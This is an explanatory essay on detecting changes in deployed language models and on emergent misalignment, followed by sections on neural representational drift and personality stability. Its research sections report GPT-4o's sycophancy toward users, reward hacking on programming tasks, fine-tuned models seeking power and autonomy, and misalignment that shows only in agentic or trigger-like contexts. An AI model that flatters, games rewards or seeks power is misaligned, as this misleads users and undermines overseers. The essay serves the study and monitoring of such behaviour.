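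The same study found that GPT-4o behaved very differently through the API and on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI presented both as the same model. It showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. A tester who used the API one month and the website the next could therefore mistake this difference for drift.

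### Monitoring with a single letter

Tests like these are slow and expensive, so few people run them regularly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a way to check an endpoint every hour for about 14 US cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They send the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply. Some services also return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and these values contain much more information than the token itself.

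Log probabilities vary slightly between requests because of numerical noise, so the method compares averages. If a token's average was −0.5 in the first batch of requests and −0.7 in the second, the difference is 0.2. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all the tokens that appeared. To check whether it is larger than noise would produce, the researchers pool both batches, randomly split them into two new groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real batches, the endpoint has probably changed.

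A model uses the same weights for every input, so if a company fine-tunes its model on legal questions, for example, the change can be detected from the reply to "x". In tests on 290 altered copies of five small models, the method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the model much less per step, was harder to detect.

The researchers then followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They reported a change only if the statistic was far outside the endpoint's usual range and also exceeded 1, which means that the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. By design, this procedure would have missed many smaller changes.

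Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but their endpoints also changed at a higher rate. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had the other three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of observation, while the seven remaining providers had 34 in 31.5. The published weights of an open model don't change, but a company that hosts the model decides how to serve it and can substitute other weights. Customers who want the original model can run it themselves.

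Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in these endpoints, using prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, because noise breaks the tie. After even a small change to the weights, it usually returns the same token every time.

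A low temperature makes the method sensitive. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and detecting the difference would take a very large number of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, the software divides the scores by 0.001 before calculating probabilities, so the gap becomes 10 and the probability rises to 99.995 per cent.

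The researchers find these prompts by sending very short texts three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer. They searched 131 endpoints and found at least one such prompt for 78 per cent. Earlier, they had monitored a smaller set of 53 endpoints for 23 days. Each day they sent up to five of the prompts, three times each. Relying on a single prompt would give too many false alarms, since a prompt with two equally likely answers gets the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. They therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

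They found eight changes. One matches a public notice from the provider Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Customers who had not read the notice and kept using the old name got answers from the new model.

Without such a notice, neither method can distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or a different type of processor. In the first study, the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The methods also don't measure whether a change matters to users. A new graphics processor might break a tie after "x" without making any answer noticeably worse. The methods are most useful as cheap checks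 for deciding when to run a longer test.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It was one of several major updates released under the same name since May 2024, each involving new training. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

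OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was a new reinforcement learning reward based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, and developers add a reward from user feedback that gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the added reward has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.7 + 0.9w. The honest answer has the higher total as long as w is below about 0.43. Above that, training makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest one.

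OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Asking people which answers they like is a poor way to detect flattery, since people often like being flattered.

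By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

It was hard for outsiders to tell what had caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted GPT-4o's system prompt from the flattering version and compared it with the one used after the reversal. He thought the differences could explain the flattery. But OpenAI changed the prompt as part of the remedy, so the two prompts would have differed even if the original had not contributed to the flattery. Only someone who could run the new weights with the old prompt, and the old weights with the new prompt, could separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt.

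### Wrong servers and missing words at Anthropic

Claude's weights had not changed when users complained about it in August 2025. In September, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three faults in the systems that serve its models.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

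The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. The third was in the step that discards unlikely tokens before the random draw. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. If this step had dropped "all" after "So long and thanks for", the probability of "the" would have risen from 0.33 to 0.59, even though the network had computed every probability correctly. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

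Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its benchmarks did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. If a misdirected request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misdirecting 0.8 per cent of requests lowers overall accuracy by 0.16 points, while misdirecting 16 per cent lowers it by 3.2 points. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also overlapped, so users on different platforms reported different symptoms. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

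In spring 2026 the company had another series of problems, this time in Claude Code. Willison (2026) notes that the models themselves did not cause them. The Decoder reports that on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" because some users were waiting too long for answers. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic explained that on 16 April it added an instruction to be less wordy, which, together with other prompt changes, worsened the code Claude wrote.

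| What changed | Where the change was | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's training | Weights | 24 April 2025 | From 28 April 2025 |
| Destination of some Sonnet 4 requests | Serving | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September 2025 |
| Probabilities of out-of-place tokens | Serving | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| Method of finding likely tokens | Serving | Late August 2025 | From 4 September 2025 |
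| Claude Code's default reasoning effort | Product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Old reasoning in Claude Code sessions | Context | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code's instruction to be brief | Context | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

Users could have described any of these changes as the model getting worse, but only the first involved new weights. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff missed the 2026 problems partly because they were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. The company's tests were also too narrow to detect a 3 per cent fall in quality. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, had better evidence. She analysed 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. She could tell from the logs that the tool's behaviour had changed, but not whether the cause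 was a new default setting or new weights.

### Whether complaints are evidence of a change

The users who complained in these cases were right, but people also complain about models that have not changed. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena. On this website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024.

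The researchers attribute this to rising expectations: as people get used to better models, an old one seems to have declined. Returning visitors became harsher, and newcomers were 11.6 points more critical than newcomers a year earlier. The study reportedly found the same trend across languages and for both easy and difficult questions.

A gradual rise in complaints is therefore weak evidence of drift. A sudden rise is stronger evidence, because users' expectations are unlikely to rise suddenly. Specific reports, such as Thai words in English answers, are also stronger evidence. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish early user reports from normal variation in feedback. Stored prompts with dated answers would have helped, because they don't depend on users' expectations.

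### Routing between models

A single name can also stand for several models. Software called a router decides where each request goes. It may choose only between identical copies of a model, to spread the load, but it can also choose between different models. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons at length. They found no indication that the API does the same. This difference may be one reason GPT-4o was less harmful on the website than through the API, though they could not test this.

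If a router sends a fraction r of requests for input x to model B and the rest to model A, the service's output distribution is

p(y | x) = (1 − r) p_A(y | x) + r p_B(y | x)

Suppose a service sends a fraction r of its requests to model B and the rest to model A. Model A refuses a certain request 90 per cent of the time, and model B refuses it 60 per cent of the time. If r is 0.1, the service refuses the request 87 per cent of the time. If the company raises r to 0.5 because model B is cheaper, the refusal rate falls to 75 per cent, although neither model has changed. Testing either model on its own would not detect this drift in the service.

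Routing also complicates sampling. If follow-up messages stay with the server that handled the first one, as they did at Anthropic, 20 questions in one conversation may test only one server, so asking each question in a new conversation gives a better picture of the service. If the router chooses a model by subject, the test also needs prompts on the sensitive subjects, because arithmetic questions alone would never reach the second model.

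### What a pinned version guarantees

Many providers let programmers pin a version by requesting a particular snapshot under a name that should always refer to it. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 identifies one snapshot of GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI switches gpt-5-chat-latest to a new snapshot whenever ChatGPT gets a new version. Pinning seems to work reasonably well at OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, or in any other OpenAI endpoint they tracked.

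Pinning normally fixes the weights but not the hardware and software that run them, so it would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's three faults in 2025. Even a name with a version number may not always refer to the same model. Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to another one. Providers also retire old snapshots. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which forced developers to switch versions regularly and made it hard for researchers to repeat each other's experiments.

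Pinning can also preserve faults. If a company had pinned the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for a service used by people in distress, the service would have kept using a version that scored 27.3 per cent on OpenAI's mental health test even after one that scored 92.6 per cent became available. A developer who pins a model therefore still has to decide when to update it.

### Testing before an update

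Regression tests can inform that decision. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies write down what their application needs from a model, group their tests by the type of harm a failure would cause, and adopt a new version only if it passes in every group. For a tool that writes programs, they suggest requiring that at least 95 per cent of database code pass its tests, that all structured data be in the right format, and that no code fail a security check. Separate thresholds keep a gain in one area from hiding negative flips in another.

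One study ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Code for logging in and for database queries was fairly stable between models, but structured data was not. One model wrapped its output in extra information, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, which the study describes as a sign of an unannounced change in infrastructure.

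These runs are too few to support that conclusion. If an unchanged model writes a function that passes 90 per cent of the time, five runs on one day will all pass and five on the next will include at least one failure about one time in four. A tester needs about 1,800 independent answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Anthropic's tests missed a drop of similar size in 2026.

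A regression test can block an update only if the customer controls when the update happens. A customer who uses a pointer such as gpt-5-chat-latest, or the chat app itself, can run the test only after the new version has arrived. The most practical arrangement is probably to run a cheap check on the endpoint every hour, run the full test whenever the check detects a change, and keep a second model ready to take over if the test fails. The full test will still catch only the kinds of failure it was designed to detect. OpenAI had extensive tests in April 2025, but none that could block a release measured flattery.

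## When the answers stay the same but the model has changed

A regression test that finds no change after an update covers only the inputs in the test. Suppose a model's weights were θ before an update and are θ′ after it. Someone who says that the model is "the same" could mean any of three things:

- The weights are unchanged: θ′ = θ.
- The input-output mapping is unchanged: p(y | x; θ′) = p(y | x; θ) for every input x and output y.
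- The test answers are unchanged: the two probabilities are equal for every x in a test set, as far as the test can measure.

If a model's weights haven't changed, it still maps inputs to responses in the same way, so its test answers stay the same, apart from noise. But a model can give the same test answers after its mapping has changed, and it can keep the same mapping after its weights have changed.

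### Different weights with the same mapping

Suppose a network has two hidden units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by an outgoing weight. The network adds the two results. If the first unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has weights of 1 and 4, an input of 5 gives 3 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 50. Swapping the units, along with their weights, changes every number in the stored list, but the output is 4 × 5 + 3 × 10, which is still 50. The outputs match for every other input too. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general formula for networks with many layers. On a real computer, adding the results in a different order could still affect the rounding.

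Doubling the first unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged, since 1.5 × 20 equals 3 × 10, but it raises the unit's activity from 10 to 20. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how large such changes can be in networks with one hidden layer. They measured how similar a network's hidden activity was for each pair of inputs. These patterns of similarity could be almost uncorrelated between two networks that computed the same function, because extra units can be active without affecting the output, and highly correlated between networks that computed different functions. A change in internal activity therefore doesn't prove that any answer has changed.

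Fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce an exact swap or rescaling. An ordinary update almost certainly changes the mapping from inputs to outputs somewhere, but a test can detect the change only if it includes inputs where the mapping changed.

### One fine-tuned model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan fine-tuned two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Only Qwen can write out its reasoning in a separate phase before it answers. Each training run used the same questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. Kaplan measured drift from the version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

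The main test measured whether a model would decline options that gave it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. It used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. Another AI model classified the answers, and the self-interest score is the percentage that declined. Because paraphrases of the same question tend to get similar answers, the analysis counted each question, rather than each paraphrase, as one independent observation.

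Each version answered every question twice, and comparing the two sets of answers served as a null test. They typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent detection rate). This was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

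| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Fall in self-interest score, Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
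| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen with reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the version of Qwen trained on 75 per cent harmful answers would have passed. Its score fell by 1.2 points, which is within the noise. The true fall was probably no more than about 3 points, though differences between servers could add an error of similar size. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points below the reference version.

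Averaging over different kinds of question can also hide a change. In a preliminary run that scored seven aspects of alignment, training Qwen entirely on harmful advice lowered its overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Even a little reasoning made the fall much smaller. When Kaplan cut Qwen's reasoning off after 256 tokens and made it answer, the fall shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7 at 75 per cent harmful and from 39.8 points to 20.4 at 100 per cent harmful, although most of the reasoning was unfinished. Allowing more than 1,024 tokens brought no further benefit.

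The next experiment replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler. Kaplan first tried a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were about the trip. Rows of dots worked better. At 75 per cent harmful, the fall was 22.9 points with nothing before the answer, 14.9 with dots and 4.7 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter. Whether filler helps at all is less certain, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

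Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Finally, reasoning raised the reference version's score from 84 to 97 per cent, which left less room for differences between versions to show. This effect can't account for most of a 30-point gap. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that include reasoning would test the first explanation.

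The reasoning did not seem to hide bad intentions. At 75 per cent harmful, the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, and only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to Kaplan, 40 to 80 per cent of that model's misaligned responses had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned final answer.

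When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question to the original Qwen, its self-interest score stayed within one point of its score with correct examples. But Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, and most of the effect of fine-tuning was also invisible in that setting.

The results come from two small models, and most proportions of harmful training data were tested in only one training run. In a larger model, the jump between 75 and 90 per cent harmful data could occur at a different proportion, or not at all. The questions also looked like test questions, so the results may not carry over to a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

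### Reading a trait before the model answers

Researchers can also look for drift in a model's internal activity. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a method of measuring a trait in that activity. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity when it shows the trait and when it does not.

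Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, apply a similar method to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They take their readings at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. For each trait, they write five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combine each prompt with 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activities in the two groups, the direction of the trait is

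d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

During fine-tuning, the researchers average the model's activity over 115 neutral prompts and take the dot product of this average with d. Real models have thousands of activity values, but this example uses two. If h⁺ is (4, 1) and h⁻ is (1, 5), then d, which is h⁺ − h⁻ scaled to length 1, is (0.6, −0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average activity from (2, 2) to (3, 1), the dot product rises from −0.4 to 1.0.

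Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the seven readings how often a fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from training data not used to fit it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms, whereas a monitor based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 8 and raised 64. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor did not always transfer to other models. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model.

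Kaplan used the same method on the medical models. Qwen's power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful answers. At 75 per cent harmful, both that reading and the self-interest score with reasoning off had made 71 per cent of their full shift, meaning the shift at 100 per cent harmful. Llama's readings and answers also moved in the same direction, but matched less closely. At 75 per cent harmful, its power-seeking reading had made 94 per cent of its full shift, and its self-interest score only about 61 per cent.

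The readings disagreed with Qwen's answers only when reasoning was on. This can happen because the method measures the model's state before the reasoning begins. Llama begins its answer directly from that state, but with reasoning on, Qwen first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, which join the context and can change its state before it answers. Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, so it is not surprising that they matched Qwen's answers in that setting. Readings taken at the end of the reasoning would show whether the model's state had moved back by then.

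A change in a reading does not by itself show that a model has become worse. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, but did not make the model's answers more self-interested. In one experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, harmless advice on extreme sports shifted a Llama model's readings 72 per cent as far as dangerous advice did. Their monitor could still distinguish the two because it used the pattern across all seven traits.

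### Whether the reasoning setting belongs to the input

Kaplan writes that the drift was there all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. One objection is that the tests with reasoning on and off used different inputs. Kaplan switched reasoning off through Qwen's chat template, which wraps each question in the markers the model expects. This changed the sequence of tokens the model received, so the reasoning setting was part of the input x. On this view, the mapping had changed and reasoning did not hide the change. The test with reasoning on left out the inputs where the change was large.

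If the input is the complete token sequence, the objection is correct. The mapping had not stayed the same with reasoning on either. If r is the reasoning and a the answer, then

p(a | x; θ) = Σ p(r | x; θ) × p(a | x, r; θ)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text. Fine-tuning can change how likely each text is without much effect on the final answers, and something like this happened to Qwen. The original model almost never used up its 8,000 tokens without answering. The version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30 per cent of the questions, and the version trained on harmful advice on 40 per cent. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again up to three times, so the self-interest score did not reflect them.

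The finding still matters to users of the model, because an operator may shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. If an operator skipped reasoning on a third of questions like those in the test, the self-interest score at 75 per cent harmful would fall by an average of ⅔ × 1.2 + ⅓ × 30.4, or about 11 points. A test with reasoning on would show a fall of only 1.2 points.

The objection does weaken the idea that the answers without reasoning reveal what the model is really like. Both sets of answers come from the same weights. The fine-tuned Qwen had one disposition when it answered directly and another when it reasoned first. The internal readings came from only one of these settings, so they can't show that either disposition is more genuine. The prompts without reasoning were also more like the training examples, which went straight from question to answer.

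### Prompts that resemble the training data

Other models also look aligned until a prompt resembles their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of harmless recipes and recipes for fish dishes that contained a poisonous ingredient, which made up 20 per cent of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

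The same study qualifies a control result from the original experiments on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code seemed harmless if users had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose. Dubiński and colleagues found that after this training, GPT-4.1 looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, as some of the training requests had. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

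Safety training can create a similar gap between tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat in Anthropic's programming environments and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then trained it further on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. On tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have missed this.

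In other cases, retraining removes nearly all of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. They were about ten times as common when a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code, but the rate was still only 0.41 per cent.

It is also uncertain how often learning to cheat makes a model broadly misaligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce the result outside Anthropic's production systems. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that misalignment was low on all but one test and that the error bars were fairly wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes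 a model that learned to cheat in some contexts without becoming broadly misaligned. These results bear on how common the problem is, but they don't make chat tests any better at detecting it in agents.

### Drifting neurons and steady behaviour

Animals can also keep behaving the same way while their brain activity changes. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left if the walls at the start were white, or right if they were black. For about a month, the researchers followed individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps convert what an animal sees into action. The mice performed almost perfectly throughout.

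On any one day, many neurons responded reliably to a place in the maze or to one of the two kinds of trial. Over the following weeks, most lost these responses or developed different ones. Only about 7 per cent of the neurons kept a consistent relationship to the task over 10 to 20 days. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Suppressing activity in this part of the brain reduced the mice's accuracy from about 85 per cent to just above chance, which showed that they needed it for the task.

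Behaviour can stay the same despite drift if many of the changes don't affect later parts of the brain. For example, if a later area adds up the activity of two neurons, a change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 leaves the total the same. Large groups of neurons have far more ways to change without affecting a particular sum. Driscoll and colleagues found that a fixed formula for inferring the type of trial from the neurons' activity still did better than chance weeks later, partly because few neurons switched their preference from one type to the other. But the formula became less accurate over time, so the mice's steady performance probably also required later areas to adjust. Similarly, in the network with swapped units, the outgoing weights had to move with the units to keep the output the same.

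The mice's success shows only that their responses to two cues stayed the same, which is the equivalent of a model's unchanged test answers. The choice of stimulus also affects how stable the neurons appear. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, found that mouse neurons responded to simple striped patterns in much the same way for weeks, while their responses to natural films drifted, so an experiment with stripes alone would have missed the drift. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports drift in people as well, with changes that vary across the area.

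Some apparent drift may come from changes in the input. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked at the same photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The places people looked at differed more between sessions that were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had not looked at and fed the results to CORnet-S, an image-recognition network modelled on the visual system. The network's weights were fixed, but its internal activity also differed more between sessions that were further apart, because the dimming had changed its input. A chatbot's memory can similarly change the full input when a user repeats the same question.

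Yuan and colleagues did not record brain activity, so their experiment shows that shifts in gaze could cause drift, but not how much drift they cause. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* makes a similar case for gradual changes in attention, arousal and running. Driscoll and colleagues accounted for running and position in the maze, and found that differences in behaviour explained only a small part of the change in activity.

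The remaining drift could come from random changes in the connections between neurons or from what the animal experiences. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* points out that random changes should make responses drift in no particular direction, while experience could make them drift in a specific one. The evidence is mixed. In one part of the brain, smelling an odour every day halves the rate at which the response to it drifts, but experience seems to make some responses in the hippocampus less stable.

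*Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists several theories of drift. It may be a fault that the brain has to compensate for, a way of marking when things happened, or a process that lets the brain keep learning. Driscoll and colleagues found some evidence linking drift to learning when they taught two of their mice new cues. Neurons that had responded to the old cues within the past ten days were more likely than others to respond to the new ones, and the mice still performed well on the old cues.

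## Whether models stabilise as developing minds do

Although neurons keep changing their responses, many of a person's abilities and habits settle during childhood and early adulthood. A language model's history looks similar at first sight, with a long pretraining on trillions of tokens and then a much shorter period of fine-tuning. This suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Developing minds change easily early in life and become more stable later.
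2. Mechanisms inside the developing mind bring about this stability.
3. Neural networks go through the same course during training.
4. Therefore, the responses of a mature model should resist further change.

If models stabilise as developing minds do, a given amount of further training should change a model's answers to old inputs less late in training than early on.

### How sensitive periods close

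The best-studied sensitive period is in vision. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found in cats that signals from the two eyes compete for neurons in the visual cortex. According to *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity*, if one eye stays closed for long enough during the sensitive period, the cortex responds less to that eye and more to the open one. In rodents, the period begins about 20 days after birth. Closing an eye before or after this period does not have this effect.

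Much of what controls the critical period is in the cortex itself. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* explains that the period cannot begin until certain inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, have matured. Benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen inhibition, can start it early, and removing an enzyme that produces the inhibitory transmitter GABA can delay it permanently. As the inhibitory neurons mature, meshes of protein and sugar called perineuronal nets form around them, and molecules in these nets limit the remodelling of connections. Faini, Aguirre and colleagues (2018) write in *Perineuronal nets control visual input via thalamic recruitment of cortical PV interneurons* that sensitive periods in the cortex close after these nets build up.

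It is less clear whether inhibition itself ends the period. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* describes evidence for several other causes. An enzyme that dissolves the material around the neurons restores plasticity in the visual cortex, and so does a drug that affects which genes are active. Animals that lack a receptor involved in limiting the growth of nerve fibres stay plastic into adulthood. *Autism* reports that transplanting immature inhibitory neurons into the visual cortex also started a second sensitive period, once the new cells had matured enough. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* discusses reopening the period as a possible treatment for brain disorders, but warns that this would also make the brain vulnerable again.

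The first two premises are well supported for vision. The brain limits its own plasticity, although experimenters can partly lift those limits. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion would be another example if, as McCauley and Henrich hold, it settles by age twenty, but the data for that are much weaker.

### Personality from childhood to old age

The rank-order stability of personality also increases with age. This is the correlation between people's scores on a trait at two ages, and it is high if the people who were most outgoing at first are still the most outgoing later. Mean-level change is the change in the average score. In an example from W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Personality Development*, everyone's agreeableness score rises by 20 points, so the average changes but the correlation is still 1.0.

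Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to an interval of 6.7 years. The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the chance that two randomly chosen people keep their order, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π if the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Age | Correlation after 6.7 years | Chance that two people keep their order |
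|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 60% |
| College years | 0.54 | 68% |
| 30 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 77% |

Later research moved the plateau to a younger age. Bleidorn and colleagues' *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which used studies published since 2005 with 178,503 participants, found that rank-order stability rose until young adulthood but hardly at all after age 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues' *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022) found that stability declined after about age 50. The evidence was strong in an Australian sample and more mixed in a German one, and changes in health seemed to account for the decline. Stability is also much lower over long intervals. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) followed Americans for 50 years and found a correlation of only 0.31, even after correcting for measurement error.

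Average levels of personality traits keep changing in adulthood. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006) found that people become more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), Wright, Krämer and colleagues used data on 166,971 people in four countries to estimate that average extraversion is 0.78 standard deviations lower at age 90 than at 15, and average conscientiousness 0.48 higher. Self-esteem, which many people would expect to vary more, rose by only 0.22. The 887 Americans they surveyed rated personality traits among the characteristics that change least over a lifetime.

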